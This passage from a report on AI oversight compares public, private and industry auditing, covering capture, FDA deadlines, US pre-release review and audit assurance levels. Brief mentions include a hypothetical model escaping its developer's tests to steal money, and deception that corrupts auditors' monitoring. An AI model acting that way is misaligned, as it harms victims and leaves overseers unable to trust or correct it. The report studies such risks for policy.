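Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They criticised King and Lenox for relying on factories' reports of changes in output, since factories might report a fall to 80% of the previous year's output as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. If a company had several plants, they used the circumstances of its other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local rules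 in New Jersey, for example, might make membership cheaper for a company without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana. They found no reduction in members' pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9% higher, enough to cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress.

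The industry then changed the programme. Its defenders told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also say that outside certification of Responsible Care began in 2002. Their data end in 2001 and King and Lenox's in 1996, so both studies show how the programme performed without certification, but not whether certification improved it.

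### How AI compares

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, since only a few companies train the most capable models. But they are not yet cohesive. The White House official who wanted them to take the lead also complained to Curi that they "haven't agreed on anything". Some of their competitors are in China, beyond the reach of an American association. Antitrust law can also restrict the penalties that competitors impose on one another.

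It is less clear that one AI company's accident would hurt the others. A disaster caused by one model could bring severe restrictions on every company, as the nuclear utilities feared after Three Mile Island. But after a smaller failure, customers might switch to a competitor, which would profit. AI companies also have no common insurer, like the nuclear industry's, that charges more for a poor safety grade.

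The lack of a strong federal regulator is a more serious gap. The White House framework is voluntary, and Curi reports a general consensus that Washington is unlikely to act soon. Voluntary schemes can fail, as one did in finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The Commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

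Rivalry may be the hardest problem. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI developers review each other's models, but Curi reports that some observers thought this unlikely because competition is so fierce. A reviewer from a competing AI company might learn how to build a better model, whereas an engineer on loan to a nuclear plant from another utility learns little that could help win the plant's customers. Even the test results are commercially sensitive, since some AI evaluations grew out of efforts to advertise what new models could do.

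Sharing reports of accidents and near misses would be easier, because companies would not have to reveal how they train their models. INPO collects such reports from its members and circulates the lessons. Members must act on the recommendations in its two most serious categories of report. In September 2026, OpenAI published a plan for public incident reporting, with outside auditors for complex cases. But the plan is voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, head of SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

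## The view that public bodies should make the critical checks

If companies' goodwill is not enough, a government can check the most dangerous systems itself. A government inspector's salary does not depend on winning the company's next contract, so F in the earlier calculation, the fees that a lenient report protects, is zero. A legislature can give the inspector power to demand documents, enter buildings and keep a product off the market. Some checks also require government secrets. For example, testing whether an AI model would help someone build a nuclear weapon takes knowledge that no state wants to give a commercial auditor. Voters can also punish politicians for an agency's failures, while a private laboratory answers to its owners.

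The argument is about which checks are too important to leave to anyone but public officials. Few supporters of this view want officials to make every check, because public inspectors are costly and slow to hire, and most audits are routine.

### Nine industries compared

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine existing auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. For each system, the researchers asked who wrote the audit's methods, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

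The study then scored the conditions in each industry. "Criticality" combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. The study measured each factor by a proxy. It judged the cost of verification by how invasive the tests were, and uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still being written.

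For market concentration, Stein and colleagues used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. They assumed that two AI developers had 25% of the market each and four had 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

That figure is higher than the 1,500 they recorded for nuclear power. Concentration matters because an agency can inspect six companies closely but cannot test every model of radio device on sale.

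The study rated every factor 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, and averaged the ratings. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were high. From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a procedure with three steps:

1. Ask how critical the check is. Severe or poorly understood risks, costly verification and sensitive information call for a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
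2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits that involve no secrets favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, the procedure gives public bodies a direct role in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight would examine how a company manages risk and, in most cases, how well it protects its models from theft. They could also run black-box benchmarks, in which the auditor sees only the questions sent to a model and its answers.

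The division of work between public bodies and private auditors could change as a field matures. In aviation, medicine and other fields, agencies learned from years of access to companies' information, which allowed them to write more standardized guidelines. Over time, private auditors took on work that officials had done. A government that leaves all early testing to private firms may not gain this knowledge, because the firms that learn the most do not always share what they learn.

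The study describes who audits whom and does not measure how well the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that an audit is likely to be good if the auditor suits the conditions. Aviation shows the risk in that assumption, since it ranks near the top for public involvement even though the Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The average score for AI is also very uncertain, ranging from 1.7, below the score for power grids, to 2.86, above the score for nuclear plants. Someone who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks could follow the same three steps and assign most of the checks to private auditors.

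### How many inspectors

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public AI auditor would need. They counted the audit staff at American agencies and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion a year in US revenue, its estimated size in 2024. The table gives seven of the nine cases, each with its average rating across all the factors they scored.

| What the agency oversees | Average rating | Audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
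|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |

Stein and colleagues place AI near the top of this table, so they conclude that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors. They call the estimate simplistic, and the nuclear row shows why. The figure there rises from 40 people to as many as 2,000 because they assume that the work grows in proportion to an industry's revenue. Counting tasks is more reliable. They assume that testing a model for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people, so a public body would need up to 120 to test one model for ten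 threats at once.

The main American body for this work, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release with the developers' cooperation. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency access to major new models before and after release. But according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also began by testing models with developers' consent and had no legal power to demand them.

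Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that Trump administration officials have since told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI has no client to please, but it cannot compel access, and voters cannot judge its reviews if they are unpublished.

### Protecting an agency from capture

More staff and stronger powers would also make an agency more worth capturing. Carpenter and Moss's book collects ways to prevent this, and its concluding chapter reviews them (Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*). The editors think American agencies already resist capture better than critics suppose, and that it usually makes more sense to repair a weakly captured agency than to abolish it.

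One remedy is to pay someone to argue for the public, since Stigler's 100 million households are unlikely to organise themselves. Daniel Schwarcz's *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* examines schemes in insurance regulation that give consumers a formal voice. It finds that these schemes work better when the representatives share a clear purpose, and when consumer organisations have expertise and public legitimacy.

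Other contributors want agencies to hear from a wider range of experts. In the book's chapter on cultural capture, James Kwak recommends academic advisory boards and an official "devil's advocate" inside the agency. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compares three public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers, and attributes the health agencies' greater independence partly to their own scientific staff. Nolan McCarty proposes giving specialists in complex fields careers that do not depend on jobs in the regulated industry. That would be hard to arrange in AI because companies offer such high salaries.

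Agencies can also serve an industry by doing nothing, which leaves no new rule for anyone to challenge. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs compares the costs and benefits of major proposed rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* points out that such a check may restrain excessive regulation but make insufficient regulation worse. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz therefore propose that the office also review agencies' inaction. Although they think the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry and depends on none, it does work for the president.

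Some of these remedies can conflict. Dividing oversight among several agencies makes collusion harder, because a company has to win over more than one. But Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty's work, warn that when expertise is scarce, splitting a small group of experts among several agencies leaves each agency more dependent on the industry. AI is probably closer to the case McCarty describes. Court review has limits too, since judges can act only after a decision and only when someone with the right to sue brings a case.

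Most of this evidence comes from case studies, and Moss and Carpenter say that research on prevention is at an early stage. The studies make it plausible that agencies with their own experts are harder to capture, but they do not show how much a consumer advocate or a devil's advocate would protect an AI agency.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of the three health agencies that Cuéllar praises. It has a large scientific staff, and no company may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the drug makers it regulates also pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the agency commits to deadlines.

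A drug maker, like a nuclear utility that pays for INPO's inspections, cannot switch to a more lenient checker. The industry as a whole has more influence than a single company, because the fee programme expires every five years and the agency negotiates its terms with the companies. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics saw a dangerous conflict of interest from the start, because the agency would come to depend on the industry's money.

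By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Faster reviews benefit patients waiting for treatment.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines also did harm. In the New England Journal of Medicine, they compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in that two-month window since 1993 (about 14 drugs) later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs (about six).

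The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter and his co-authors published corrections later that year but maintained that the link held. In a 2012 paper in the American Journal of Political Science, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals and safety warnings afterwards.

The two studies were led by the same researcher, so they are not fully independent evidence, and the first rests on about 20 troubled drugs. Reviewers may also spend the most time on drugs that were doubtful to begin with, which would produce some of the difference even if no one rushed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if officials sometimes approved a drug to meet a deadline when they would otherwise have asked another question.

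The studies are stronger evidence against deadlines than against fees. An agency funded entirely by taxpayers could face the same pressure if Congress set the same deadlines. Carpenter and his co-authors drew a similar lesson in 2008, and Psychiatric Times quotes their advice to rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines". An industry that pays for more reviewers may improve an agency's work, but it should not also help decide how quickly those reviewers must finish.

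### Political discretion

An agency can be independent of an industry and still serve a politician. In Moss and Carpenter's book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected mine safety enforcement, beyond the industry's influence. Accountability to voters can also weaken oversight. Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster, attributes part of the agency's friendliness to industry to voters and legislators who wanted the oil.

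American oversight of AI has changed direction with each president. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that Donald Trump, within hours of taking office in January 2025, rescinded an order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order of his own. According to an article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

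Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June, which cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to a maximum of 30. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is better evidence of capture than most, because the industry acted and the text then changed in its favour. But there is no proof that 90 days would have served the public better.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells officials to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence.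 The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to identify the risks. The concern about short reviews is similar to the one about the FDA's deadlines, although drug reviewers had at least six months.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes the company's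 announcement that access would start to return on 1 July.

The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours, which no private auditor could do. Whether this government should have done so is less clear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained basis for the action. The category that would have covered the models themselves came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in 2025. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute was the real motive and calls the result arbitrary, but it agrees with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

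OpenAI was soon affected too. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal advocacy group that often criticises Trump, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute similarly complained to Semafor about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

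Few people can check whether they are right, because the administration has kept the framework secret, though it briefed a handful of companies in early August. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that the text excludes open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define which capabilities count as state of the art. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article from October, says the unknowns include which models the framework covers and who may see it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent sources.

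The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration had declined to produce key records despite an agreement in September. The government's index of what it withheld, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

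Some of this secrecy is justified because publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train their models to pass it. That does not explain why the public and companies outside the briefing may not know which models the framework covers or who approves a release. Without that information, no one can tell whether officials treat competitors alike. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and the favoured company could lobby for this, which would combine political abuse with capture.

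The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This would preserve the main advantage of a public body, which is that it can stop a dangerous release, and officials would have to defend each use of the power. But Congress would have to pass a law, and until it does, much of American AI oversight rests on executive decisions that the next president could reverse.

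## The view that licensed private auditors should do the checking

Private auditors could do the checking while a government supervises them. They can pay engineers more than an agency can, and unlike a trade association they would need a government licence to work. Supporters disagree about how to keep the auditors strict. Some rely on competition, with the government measuring results and withdrawing the licence of any auditor whose clients do badly. Others want a profession like accountancy, in which auditors follow common standards and an oversight body inspects their work.

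### Regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and agencies cannot write detailed technical rules for AI fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but then engineers settle questions that Hadfield and Clark think democratic governments should decide, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. The paper therefore proposes that the government choose the goals and private regulators work out the methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

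For self-driving cars, their scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, once each has shown that its methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires every car company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the company can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets its own requirements and can fine companies that break them. It might demand the cars' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving.
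5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often.

Hadfield and Clark argue that if companies could switch regulators, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because the licence fixes the outcomes they must achieve. A regulator that found a cheaper way to keep accidents below the limit would win clients. Hadfield and Clark also expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in monitoring tools that a public agency would not build. The government could watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated.

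This argument is strong for cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but weaker for rare disasters. Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can wait for attacks to happen and then count them, so Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts decide whether each testing company's work justifies "high confidence" in a model's safety. The experts would then have to judge the tests rather than outcomes, and if they judged badly, a testing company that cut corners could keep its licence for years.

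The scheme could also work across borders. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check face recognition systems for bias in different ways. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses numbers 1 to 6, and the United Arab Emirates licenses numbers 4 to 7. A company that hires number 4 can sell in all three countries, even though their governments never agreed on a common standard.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

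Ball, who credits Hadfield and Clark as a major inspiration, would make the system voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish their own safety standards and audit participating developers once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. California's SB 813 uses the related idea of an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates to assess AI systems or developers.

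If a criminal used a certified model to empty a stranger's bank account, the victim could not sue the developer, just as victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. But the victim could sue if the model had escaped from the developer's own tests and stolen the money by itself. Developers would also lose their protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

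This gives developers a reason to join without forcing them to, but a developer that expects to fail the audit can stay out and risk being sued. Ball's proposal also allows more lenient standards than Hadfield and Clark's does. The private bodies would write their own standards, and lawmakers might set measurable targets only later, once they had more data. Until then, a body could attract clients by setting easier standards.

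Ball's main safeguard is the threat of revocation. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their legal protection at once. This raises L, the auditor's loss from exposure in the earlier calculation for paid auditors, and gives careful developers a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct. Even then, a commission might hesitate to expose several careful companies to lawsuits because their certifier had been lax with another.

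### A model of how to pay regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In their model of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, each regulator decides whether to invest in good methods. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but ends up 1 unit worse off than one that doesn't invest and catches nobody.

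Companies see how careful their regulator is before they act. Skipping safety work lets a company develop AI faster and perhaps win the market, at the risk of a disaster. If the regulator catches the company, it slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its regulator is careful. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn more.

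The interesting cases are those where a company profits from skipping safety but society is worse off as a result. The table shows what regulators earn in these cases, assuming that companies are safe only under a careful regulator and that the government offers 1.2 units. The flat-fee row is derived from the same figures.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
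|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for every company overseen | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that the government takes back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee does not encourage care, because careless regulators collect it too. Bounties for catching unsafe companies also fail. Companies behave well under a careful regulator, which then has nobody to catch, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to cutting corners. The third arrangement works because it also pays regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour. The fee only has to exceed 1 unit, the extra cost of being careful.

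Even then, some regulators stay careless. If companies become safe whichever regulator checks them, a careless regulator keeps the full 1.2 units while a careful one earns 0.2. Regulators can then become complacent, which allows unsafe behaviour to return.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. The market slowed them less in those cases, because its regulators stopped investing when they could not deter unsafe behaviour. That advantage matters less if AI accidents would do great harm to people outside the industry.

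The model gives good reason to avoid bounties, but it is little help in understanding how companies might shop for lenient regulators, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. The best arrangement also requires the government to discover what a regulator missed, so the government would need capable inspectors of its own.

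### A profession with common standards

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put more trust in professional standards than in competition. The paper's 48 authors include Ball and staff of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models and could gain work from the proposal. Not every author endorses every claim.

Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

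- people deliberately misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks;
- AI systems behaving in ways that nobody intended;
- theft of models or users' data, or tampering with models;
- harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. For example, a chatbot might have excellent safeguards while the company stored the underlying model so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards.

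Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
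| 2. Moderate | Several months | Partial access to models' internal workings, safety records and staff interviews | Secret models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

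Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, the auditor assumes the company is not actively lying. Such audits could catch carelessness, such as a release that skipped a required safety check, but they would probably miss a dangerous model that the company had hidden. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

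Developers worry that auditors with deep access could leak their secrets, so auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The company should not see the auditors' tests, because it could train its models to pass them. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and an audit would lapse if the company changed its systems enough that those conditions no longer held.

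To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. They would also require a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to look for an auditor with easier terms.

They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), David Manheim and colleagues make a related proposal for a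 permanent board that would keep audit methods up to date. They argue that publishing more standards could do harm, because companies may ignore them and AI changes quickly.

There is not yet much of an AI auditing profession to oversee. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

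### Auditors whom the company has not hired

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, doubt that hired auditors provide much outside scrutiny. They argue that if a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the limits of the audit and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit from a consultancy but controlled its scope and how the public heard about the results. Readers of the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

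Outsiders have found problems that official testers missed. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of face recognition software did not measure differences between racial groups until outside researchers ran an audit called Gender Shades. For years, the tests had overlooked that systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

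Like government inspectors, outsiders don't depend on fees from the companies they check, but those companies can retaliate against them for being strict. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly.

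Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look. When a company commissions an audit, they see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes a similar case for including civil society groups in the EU's system of AI audits. It adds that companies can learn to game fixed standards, and that outside groups would not have to follow those standards.

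Outsiders are best at examining products they can use or buy. They usually cannot see a developer's unreleased models, security or internal decisions, which are central to Brundage and colleagues' proposal. They could therefore challenge a hired auditor's conclusions about a chatbot, but could not replace the auditor in checking whether the developer protects its models from theft.

### Fees, scarce experts and weak supervision

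The small number of frontier developers makes it hard for an auditor to be financially independent. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that a client threatens an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15% of the auditor's revenue. If there are six frontier developers, as Stein and colleagues assumed, even a firm that audited all six for equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each. If three firms had two clients each, every client would supply half. Brundage and colleagues suggest either setting a higher limit for AI or using auditors that also have other kinds of client. Hadfield and Clark admit that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators.

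Nobody has settled who should pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the audited company pay for level 3 audits, but not for levels 1 and 2. They discuss payment by insurers, funds run by regulators and a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because the evidence is limited. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Weak rules on independence may also do little. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that auditors under New York City's law on biased hiring software have an incentive to meet only the law's minimum requirements for independence, even if those are too low to ensure good audits.

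Experts are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. They suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, and letting specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. Hadfield and Clark hope that engineers will leave AI companies to start private regulators. Ball expects some of the expertise to come from the industry, so he suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private bodies and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

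The government would still need its own experts to judge the auditors. Hadfield and Clark point to two cases in which it failed to supervise private checkers adequately. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets would fail in the same way under a government unwilling to supervise the private regulators.

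## Whether competition among checkers lowers standards

Private regulators might compete on efficiency, as Hadfield and Clark expect, or on leniency, depending on who hires them. An investor would want the credit rating agency that best predicts which companies will default, but a company choosing an agency to rate its own bonds would prefer the one that gives the highest rating, since a better rating lowers its borrowing costs.

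### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. It also fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage cannot attract customers by charging less. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage may also lose their repair work. Garages therefore have an incentive to pass cars that should fail.

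*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so the station passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect was slightly larger with controls for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

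Places with many garages might differ from other places in ways that these controls miss. But stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Nearby rivals also did not affect the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

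A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The test allows two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick works more often on old cars. Each extra rival raised the old cars' pass rate by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain unless mechanics were cheating.

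Stations in their first year responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Most new stations close within two years, and because the state fixes prices, they cannot win customers with an introductory discount.

Bennett and colleagues make a strong case that competition caused some of the leniency, but competition accounts for only a small part of it. The average station had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, so by this estimate nearby competition led stations to pass only a few percent of the cars that should have failed. Earlier studies of an older test, which was easier to cheat, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50% of such cars. A garage with no close rival still wants repair work, and its customers can drive a little further. Limiting the number of garages in each neighbourhood would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

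### Fitch's entry into credit rating

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, began to expand through mergers in 1997. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Under the issuer-pays model, the agencies' customers were the companies they rated. Many policymakers still welcomed more competition because they expected it to make ratings more reliable.

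Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while its share in air, water and truck transport rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition improved ratings, ratings from Moody's and S&P should have become more accurate in the industries where Fitch grew fastest.

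Credit ratings became more generous and less accurate as Fitch's market share rose. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. After controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, the figure was one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Ratings also became worse at predicting default, in one version of the analysis by a large margin. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, the safer category, when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

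In the earlier calculation for paid auditors, competition can increase F, the fees that leniency protects, because a disappointed client can go elsewhere. It can also reduce L, the loss from exposure, because a good reputation is worth less once rivals take some of the future business. Becker and Milbourn think the second effect is the more likely explanation. The chance of exposure, p, was already low, since agencies rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before they mature.

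To test another explanation, Becker and Milbourn checked whether defaults were unusually hard to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, and found that accounting data predicted them no worse there. However, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

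The evidence on ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers the years 2000 to 2016 and finds that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so its rivals did not simply copy it. The study also finds that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore less settled for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

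### Rating shopping

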